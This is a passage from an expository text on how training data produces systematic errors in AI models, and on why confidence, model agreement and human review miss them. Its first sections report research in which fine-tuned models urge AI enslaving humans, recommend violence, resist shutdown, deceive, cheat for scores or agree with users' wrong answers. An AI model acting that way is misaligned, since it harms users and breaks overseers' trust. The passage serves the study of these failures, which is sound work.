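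The model learned to write insecure code and did so for more than 80% of new programming requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and it recommended violence to people who had asked for ordinary advice. Such answers made up 20% of its responses to a chosen set of questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

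The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. These figures come from only eight main questions, which the researchers selected to reveal the problem, so they do not measure how often a user would see such answers.

Several comparisons narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so programming exercises alone were not responsible. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so but did not volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code models, which did volunteer such answers, usually still refused openly harmful requests.

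In one comparison, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to use in teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear, so the code alone cannot have caused it. They suggest that the intent implied by the examples made the difference, since someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code probably means harm, while someone who supplies it for a lesson is being helpful.

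### What examples imply about the speaker

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why the request could matter so much. Suppose a learner treats the speaker in its examples as unknown and considers two possibilities, helpful and malicious. After n examples, the odds that the speaker is malicious are

odds before × (probability of such an answer from a malicious speaker / probability from a helpful one)ⁿ

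A helpful programmer rarely hides a flaw in code unless asked, so the ratio is large when the flaw was not requested, and the odds rise quickly. When the user asks for a flaw, both speakers would provide it, so the ratio is about 1 and even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged. Nobody has shown that language models carry out this calculation, but it describes what the experiment found.

This explanation also fits an earlier experiment described in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), in which fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century. The names were harmless and correct for their time, but they were evidence of when the speaker lived. If the odds of a nineteenth-century speaker start at 1 to 1,000, and such a speaker is ten times as likely as a modern one to use each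 old name, three names make the odds even and six raise them to 1,000 to 1.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a case that is harder to explain. A model they fine-tuned on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also became broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model still associated the unpopular tastes with bad intent, but few people would infer malice from a taste in music. An explanation that can be applied to almost any dataset after the fact is of limited use for predicting which datasets are risky.

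Tan and colleagues used the idea to develop a remedy. They fine-tune the model on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leave that instruction out when the model is in use. In a simple test, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. With the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals often but to answer ordinary questions in English.

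They then took three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code and the unpopular tastes, and added an instruction that described the assistant as malicious. The models gave far fewer harmful answers to unrelated questions but still learned what the examples directly demonstrated, such as writing insecure code. For the insecure code, an instruction that described the assistant's code as often containing a subtle error also reduced the harmful answers, but a very similar instruction that left out the error did not.

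According to the researchers, the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less to change. As with the pictures of birds, the push towards a training answer is 1 minus the probability the model already assigns to it. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

However, the models still gave misaligned answers in very rare cases without any special instruction, and some instructions about writing code could trigger them again. Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. Those models may have learned to limit the bad behaviour to certain contexts, which weakens the claim that an innocent request made the examples harmless. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on example answers, not training by reward.

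### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

Language models can also learn from patterns that a reader cannot see, unlike the old names in a dataset, which a person who knows about birds could notice. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls. The teacher then produced lists of numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned another model, the student, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the preference had no such effect.

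Harmful traits passed on in the same way. When the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, about 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, at least ten times the rate for students of ordinary teachers. This happened even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. They found a similar effect when they trained students on the teacher's written reasoning on school mathematics problems, keeping only correct solutions without visible signs of misalignment. The rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

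This transfer, which the researchers call subliminal learning, generally works only if the teacher and student started as the same model or as closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but other mismatched pairs could not. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt did not transfer the preference either, so the lists do not seem to contain a message that a model can read.

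A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. If the student learns to copy that output under a squared penalty, its weights move in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

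δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²

Because a squared length is never negative, the student never moves against the teacher's change and almost always moves partly in the same direction, whatever the input is about. If the student had started with different weights, the gap between the outputs would also reflect that difference, and copying the teacher could move the student in any direction.

Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a single small training step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the theorem can't be used to predict how strongly a trait will transfer. In experiments with openly available models, some animal preferences did not transfer at all, for unknown reasons.

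Developers often train new models on the output of earlier ones, so the condition is easy to meet. When it is met, removing suspicious examples may not be enough, and developers may also need to know which model produced the data.

### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, but training had a side effect of this kind in at least one released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that part of Opus 4.7's training focused on business skills and on resisting other AI agents that try to exploit the model. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left it out of Opus 4.8.

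Removing it had a drawback. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. The table shows the final balances at two settings for how much effort the model puts into a task.

| | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
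| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 being easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Andon Labs found no clear instances of the concerning behaviour seen in other recent models. At launch, Anthropic also reported that misaligned behaviour such as deception was substantially rarer in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7.

The two models may differ in many other ways, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from dropping the business training. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the training led to dishonesty. A good negotiator conceals information from the other side, and the model may have learned to conceal things more generally. Unlike the researchers who made the insecure-code dataset, Anthropic was trying to teach something useful. It has since been working on training that improves business skills without this side effect.

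### Can anyone predict the side effects?

Ye and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, tested whether people could spot such effects by reading the data. They built a collection of 6,575 small datasets that each make some unexpected behaviour more common, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One contains everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but a model fine-tuned on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

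In the study, 21 machine learning researchers read samples from these datasets and guessed which of eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Many datasets caused more than one, so a random guess would be right half the time. The table also shows a stricter score, which counts a guess as correct only if it matches the behaviour the dataset's makers intended.

| | Named a behaviour the dataset caused | Named the intended behaviour |
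|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, did far better on both scores, though its 86% somewhat overstates its ability. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. Giving that answer every time would have been right slightly more often than the researchers were.

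Ye and colleagues looked for datasets with surprising effects, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training data has them. The effects were often modest, and some vanished when the researchers repeated the training. Each dataset was artificial and much smaller than those used for commercial models. Even so, the results suggest that even if a developer reads the data carefully, they may not find every side effect.

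### Three explanations

Ye and colleagues list three kinds of proposed explanation for these effects. The first, persona selection, is that a model learns from general text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning changes which one it imitates. If this is right, the side effects should fit together as a recognisable character, and they should disappear if the examples include an innocent reason. The results with the bird names and the teaching requests are both consistent with this explanation.

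In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most gave many different answers and often failed to name their real developer. Tagade and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had unsettled the assistant's normal character without replacing it with a stable new one, such as a coherent villain.

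They also found that the damage from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes was easy to repair. Further training on any of four harmless tasks, including general-knowledge questions, lowered the model's average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the original model.

On the second view, all this is ordinary learning from data, in which models extend what they have learned to similar cases. Side effects should then be stronger when a question resembles the training examples and weaker when the data include counterexamples. Murray and colleagues confirmed the effect of counterexamples with the invention questions. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the form of Python code. But this view must also explain which cases a model treats as similar, since few people would have considered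 recorder solos similar to malice.

The third explanation is geometric. Models represent concepts as directions in long lists of numbers, and if two behaviours depend on overlapping directions, training one will shift the other, even if a reader would see no connection between them. If this explanation is right, measuring the model's internals should predict side effects better than reading the training data. Tagade and colleagues cite work in which models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed a shared internal representation of misalignment, and other work in which a single direction predicted whether a model would become misaligned. Subliminal learning also fits this explanation, because it depends on the model's starting weights.

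These explanations can be true together, since a persona could correspond to a direction inside the model. Their relative importance may differ between cases. Ye and colleagues created their datasets with one small model, yet 72% of the datasets had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. Unlike the preference for owls, most of these effects therefore can't depend on one model's particular weights.

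The share was 84% for datasets whose intended effect all three AI judges guessed from the examples, and 53% for those whose effect none of them guessed. Perhaps different models draw similar conclusions from what a text means, while effects that no reader can see depend more on the individual model. But weak effects could also explain this pattern, because they may be harder to guess and less likely to appear in another model.

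## Why do confidence, agreement and human review miss these errors?

Tracing a wrong answer to the examples that caused it takes much work and access to the training data, so most people who use a model rely on easier signs that an answer is sound: the model is confident, other models agree with it, it gives the same answer again, its explanation looks sensible, or a person has checked the result. These signs work better against random errors than against systematic ones.

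### Confident about a faulty record

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with how often the recorded label occurs, so it cannot detect faults in the labels. In the school example, clerks wrongly rejected 60 of 100 applicants with a foreign diploma. A model that gives each of the 100 a 60% chance of rejection is perfectly calibrated, although all of them deserved a place.

Let Y be 1 if an applicant deserves rejection and 0 if not, and let the recorded label again be Y + B, where B is the distortion. If a model is calibrated to the labels, then among applicants with the score s

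P(Y = 1 | s) = s − E[B | s]

For the foreign diplomas, this is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A calibration check compares s with the labels, so it cannot measure E[B | s]. The health-cost score passed such a check for both Black and White patients.

The more consistently the clerks err, the more confident the model becomes. If they had rejected all 100 applicants, it would predict rejection with near certainty. Suppose the school asks a person to review only the files on which the model is less than 90% confident. The reviewer will see the files with foreign diplomas only if the clerks were inconsistent about them.

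Calibration is a much better check when the record is reliable. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Comparing the models' estimates with the already known outcomes showed that they were on average 7 to 14 percentage points too high.

### Five models, one mistake

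Suppose five models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that three, four or all five are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

If all five models make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single model. The table also shows an intermediate case, in which all five models get the same tenth of the questions wrong and their errors on the rest are independent.

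| How often the majority is wrong | One model | Five models | Fifteen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| A tenth of the questions mislead every model | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Identical errors | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, adding models removes the independent errors but leaves the 10% unchanged. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion under more general assumptions.

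Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company, architecture and size.

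Some of this agreement has causes other than shared misconceptions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may choose them more often. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because models that answer correctly would all be marked wrong for giving the same answer.

### Nine judges with two votes

If k voters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

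k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. However large k becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation between models was 0.39. The nine models were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6.

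All nine models were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these shared errors, the models labeled a pair a contradiction when most people did not. When the nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs and on a task of choosing the more likely of two explanations.

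| | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

Two features of the test make the panel look worse than it might elsewhere. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. Kohli also used the same answers to pick the best single model and to compare it with the panel, which slightly overstates that model's performance, though probably not by as much as the 6.5 points in the second row.

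*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found a similar result. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a user wouldn't have known which one to believe. In a more extreme case, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between trading signals from language models, which makes three signals equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

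Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate expected from their pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key.

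### Does it help to mix developers?

One might hope to avoid shared errors by combining models from different developers. Suppose two models accept false claims at the rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Both will accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured shared error in pairs drawn from 15 open models. It used probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher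 for pairs from different families.

The formula shows why the gain is small. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces shared errors to 6.8%. A second model from another company may therefore be a poor choice if it is less accurate.

Some measures exaggerate how much models have in common. Spiro reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between the three forecasting models and concludes that they act almost as a single source. But that study calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so every model's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1 without sharing any mistaken belief.

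The models were also old and answered the questions after the events had happened. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because the models had probably seen their outcomes in training, though excluding these left the correlation at 0.78. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", which is better evidence of a shared error.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used strong models as judges and found that they overrated weaker models, because a judge marks wrong answers correct when they match its own. The judges underrated models that were more accurate than themselves.

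In a simulated job market, the same researchers had 20 models rate real CVs, and each firm invited the top quarter of applicants to an interview. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no invitation. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one firm's model misjudged could not count on the next firm's model to judge them more fairly.

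### Asking the same model again

Repeating a question removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed (*Model Capability Dominates*, 2026). If the errors of different attempts have a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent votes. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not help in the paper's tests.

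A better approach is to ask questions whose answers must differ. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so detecting this error doesn't require an answer key.

Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in six of those they both accept the true claim too. These contradictions reveal six shared errors. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, so shared contradictions do not reveal the error. In the researchers' tests on models' written answers, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. A model trained to avoid contradictions would produce fewer of them, even if it was no more accurate.

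Developers train models for consistency partly because it doesn't require labels. In one method, a model writes three answers to each question, and the developer trains it on the one it assigned the highest probability. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods. They first gave seven open models one of four faults, then measured whether consistency training reduced it.

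| Fault | Number of runs | Runs in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly harmful answers after training on risky financial advice | 160 | 72% |
| Cheating to get a high score | 175 | 63% |
| Judging restaurant reviews by whether they mention "ambiance" | 173 | 50% |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 174 | 25% |

To create the restaurant fault, the researchers kept only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. The models learned to treat the word as a sign of a good review. Consistency training strengthened their reliance on this shortcut about as often as it weakened it.

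The fault that usually grew came from about 20 training examples in which users asked a model to check a correct solution to an arithmetic problem, and the model confirmed it. These examples fit both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm every answer", and the models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Africa and Mani suggest this fault grew because it was stable. Agreeing with the user takes much the same form every time, while cheating varied a lot between answers.

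In further tests, agreement with wrong answers did not grow when the researchers trained models on a single answer the models had produced, without selecting for consistency, so the selection seems to matter. The increase under consistency training was also concentrated in base models, which have had no post-training. It averaged 19.8 percentage points for two Llama base models, but there was almost no change for the versions trained as assistants. Because the researchers implanted all four faults, the results show what consistency training can do to a fault, but not how often it harms a commercial model.

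### Explanations that reveal the error

Doctors might catch a biased prediction if they could see what it was based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI to establish each group's normal accuracy, according to HealthDay News (2023). In other cases they saw a model's prediction and were randomly assigned to see it with or without an explanation.

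Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from deliberately biased models, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so they were not misleading. A clinician who suspected that the model was using age could have recognised this as a clue, but to anyone else the highlighted bone may look like one more detail in the scan. The experiment used written cases and only one form of explanation, so a clearer one might still work.

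Later evidence on explanations is mostly discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when the researchers added highlighted images. The gain from adding the images was too small to distinguish from chance. In another study in the same review, 118 people without medical expertise understood and trusted a model more when they saw how an image would have to change to alter its prediction, but greater trust does not help when the prediction is wrong.

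A review and meta-analysis found that explanations did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites it alongside studies in which explanations made people rely on AI more.

### People who kept the machine's mistake

A reviewer who works with a biased model may also learn its bias. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. Some participants also saw recommendations, supposedly from an AI, that were right for 50 of 60 samples. The recommendations were wrong for the other ten, which were all of the samples with 40% dark cells.

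The first experiment involved 169 psychology students. Those who saw the recommendations misclassified 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. Two further experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase. The table shows error rates for the samples with 40% dark cells.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
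| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI continued to make its mistake after it was removed. When new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, they also chose the category the AI's mistake favoured more often than other participants did. Practising alone first did not prevent this, as the last row shows. Noticing errors did not prevent it either. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected errors in the recommendations.

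The averages hide large differences between people, and the volunteers were not doctors responsible for patients. The second phase followed the first in the same session, so the experiments don't show how long the habit lasts, although the paper describes the influence as long-term. The task was also so easy that the AI could barely improve on people's own answers. In real work, following a model often improves results, as it did for the neurosurgeons, and that makes its occasional systematic errors harder to resist.

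Other studies suggest that the effect extends beyond this task. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that, across a range of tasks, people became more biased after repeatedly interacting with biased AI. Vicente and Matute also describe an earlier experiment on mental health emergencies, in which biased advice strongly influenced both experts and non-experts, while participants who received no advice showed no bias.

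### When reviewers do catch errors

Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning helps people catch an AI's errors. They told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told a second group that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The study included 175 students in total. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong.

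| What participants heard | With AI | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The first two statements are equivalent, yet the one that mentioned errors seemed to work better. The statistical support is limited, because the only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, in the second half of the phase with AI. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the habit, but people who used the AI with the warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

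Participants also estimated how often the AI had been wrong, which was 17% of the time. The group given no figure came closest, with an average estimate of 22%, but followed the bad advice most often. A reviewer can't tell from a model's overall error rate which cases to distrust, and here every error occurred on a single type of sample.

People also follow a model less if they see it fail early on, according to some of the studies that Vicente and Matute review. But they may then reject good advice as well.

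Reviewers seem to do better when they have other evidence and a reason to use it. Conflicting model scores hardly influenced the university admissions officers, who also had essays and recommendation letters. Forecasters on Metaculus learn how each question turned out, and their combined predictions were much more accurate than those of Spiro's three models. Spiro found no clear sign that these forecasters moved towards the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

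## How can such errors be found and reduced?

Finding out which answers to distrust takes a test that suits the fault, because a test that exposes one fault can miss another completely.

| Suspected fault | Test that can reveal it | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that works only at the training sites | External validation | Labelled cases from another place or time |
| A shortcut that fails for some kinds of case | A separate score for each subgroup | Subgroup labels, and enough cases in the rare subgroups |
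| Reliance on a particular feature | Changing that feature and holding the rest fixed | A suspicion, and a realistic way to make the change |
| Reliance on a visible cue nobody suspects | Heat maps grouped across many images | Someone who can interpret the groups |
| Wrong or ambiguous labels | Relabelling a sample | Written definitions and annotators with different habits |
| A proxy label | Comparison with a better measure | That measure, for at least some cases |
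| Several rules that fit equally well | Training several models and comparing them | Cases on which the rules differ |

### Scores by subgroup and by source

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained networks on deliberately skewed image collections. One collection contained microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images differ in tint. In the training set, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other.

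The network scored 99.0% on held-back images with the same skew. It scored 55.3% on test images in which all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis were equally common, and 9.2% on the worst combination.

Such scores are reliable only when they are based on enough cases. The held-back set had only two images of each rare combination. A model that is right half the time on such images has a 25% chance of getting both right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will get both right and look repaired.

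External validation, which tests a model on data from other sources, doesn't need subgroup labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that developers use to compare document classifiers. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and belong to 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and résumé. Models that use only the page image lost up to 28 points of accuracy when tested on documents from elsewhere, while models that use the text lost 3 to 4. But external validation can miss a model's reliance on a cue that works everywhere, such as a chest drain.

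### Changing one thing at a time

Lawyers had stamped identification codes on 92% of the tobacco pages. Larson and Leach gave a classifier only features of these codes, and it chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. This shows that the codes carry information about the category, but not that an ordinary model uses it. Removing the codes from the pages showed that a leading model did use it, because its accuracy fell by 11.0 points.

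Part of such a drop could come from the editing itself, if the edited pages look unlike anything in the training data. Erasing patches of the same size elsewhere on the page would give a baseline. DeGrave and colleagues similarly compared swapping the left-right markers on X-rays with swapping random patches.

If nobody has a particular feature in mind, software can look for one by altering a picture as little as possible until the model changes its answer. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where the smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. In one case, the software changed the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth.

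### The tag on the horse photographs

A heat map shows which parts of an image contributed to a model's answer. One method divides the model's final score among the units in the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each unit's share in the same way among the units that fed it, and continues back through the layers until it reaches the pixels. The pixel values add up to the original score.

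Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used such heat maps to examine a model that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The model relied mainly on a source tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. A neural network trained on the same collection was also accurate, but its heat map highlighted the horse and rider. The title refers to Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary body language (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *The Clever Hans Mirage*).

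A single heat map can't show how often a model uses a cue, and inspecting thousands of them one by one is impractical. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used software to group similar maps. A person then judges whether each group represents a sound way of reaching the answer.

Delzer and Bender found this hard in practice. Their groups were almost perfect when the misleading cue was the brightness of a plain background. With the watermarked faces, however, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces they assigned to the bold-watermark group belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so they had to draw the boundaries by hand, and they already knew which cue to look for.

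In another collection, the method grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, the planted cue. The researchers counted this as a failure, but they suspected that background colour was linked to the label in their sample. If it was, the method had found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Heat maps can also misidentify what a model uses. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, cite earlier work in which many popular kinds of heat map failed basic sanity checks.

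### Auditing the labels

None of these tests would reveal a fault in the labels themselves. The 2021 audit that found an average error rate of 3.3% in ten test sets also showed that correcting the labels can change which model ranks first. Larson and Leach found that about 10.5% of the labels in the tobacco documents were wrong, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters.

The review covered all 400,000 pages, but estimating the overall rate takes far fewer. If the true rate is 10.5%, a random sample of 400 pages would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of it. But that sample would contain only about 25 pages from each category, too few to measure most categories separately.

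The best reported accuracy on this collection is 98.8%. If about a tenth of the test labels are also wrong, a model that always gave the correct category would score only about 89.5%. The best model, which disagrees with 1.2% of the labels, would then have reproduced at least 89% of the wrong ones.

Two features of the data help to explain how it could. About 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a wrong label that a model memorises in training can appear again in the test. Some of the errors may also follow a pattern. The original release did not define the categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own definitions, and some "errors" may be labels from indexers who consistently used different ones.

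The researchers then corrected all the defects they had found and retrained 13 models. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points, even though the models could no longer use the codes or the duplicates. The most accurate, LayoutLMv3, reached 96.5%.

Relabelling works only if the new annotators don't share the original annotators' biases. A second panel at St George's, seeing the same names, might have penalised the same applicants.

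### Searching for unexpected associations

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations in models that match pictures to words. The method needs no labels or list of suspected associations. One model writes a caption for every picture in a collection, and another extracts the things and qualities mentioned, such as "tie" or "smiling". The model under test then ranks the pictures by how well they fit a query. SPELUNKA compares how often each extracted item appears among the top results with how often it appears in the whole collection.

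When the researchers used one model to search a collection of faces for "person", Asian women's share of the top results was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the collection, and Asian men's was 16.9 points higher. The researchers could check 15 associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction there, so most of them seem to come from the models rather than from one set of pictures.

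The captions may themselves be biased, but Parent and colleagues prove that this needn't change the direction of an association. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile in a share α of the pictures that have one and in a share β of those that don't. Then, on average,

observed gap = (α − β) × true gap

If α is 60% and β is 10%, a true gap of 20 points appears as a gap of 10. The gap shrinks but keeps its sign whenever α is larger than β.

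The proof assumes that α and β are the same among the top results as in the whole collection. Suppose the captioning model detects smiles more reliably on women, and the model under test ranks women higher. Smiles will then seem over-represented at the top even if they are equally common everywhere. Different captioning models gave similar results, which is reassuring unless those models share the bias. SPELUNKA also can't determine whether an association is harmful, so a person has to read the list.

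### What existing data cannot show

Some faults cannot be detected from the data. Existing records don't show how asthma patients would have fared without intensive care, whether refused borrowers would have repaid, which offences the police missed, or which zeros meant "not asked". The grower's red and green tomatoes also can't show whether the machine uses colour or feel.

Each of these requires new information, such as a soft green tomato, a loan to someone the bank would normally refuse, or a record of why a doctor chose a treatment. A tester can make an artificial picture of a soft green tomato and see how the machine classifies it, but someone who knows the variety still has to say whether such a tomato is ripe.

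### Training for the worst subgroup

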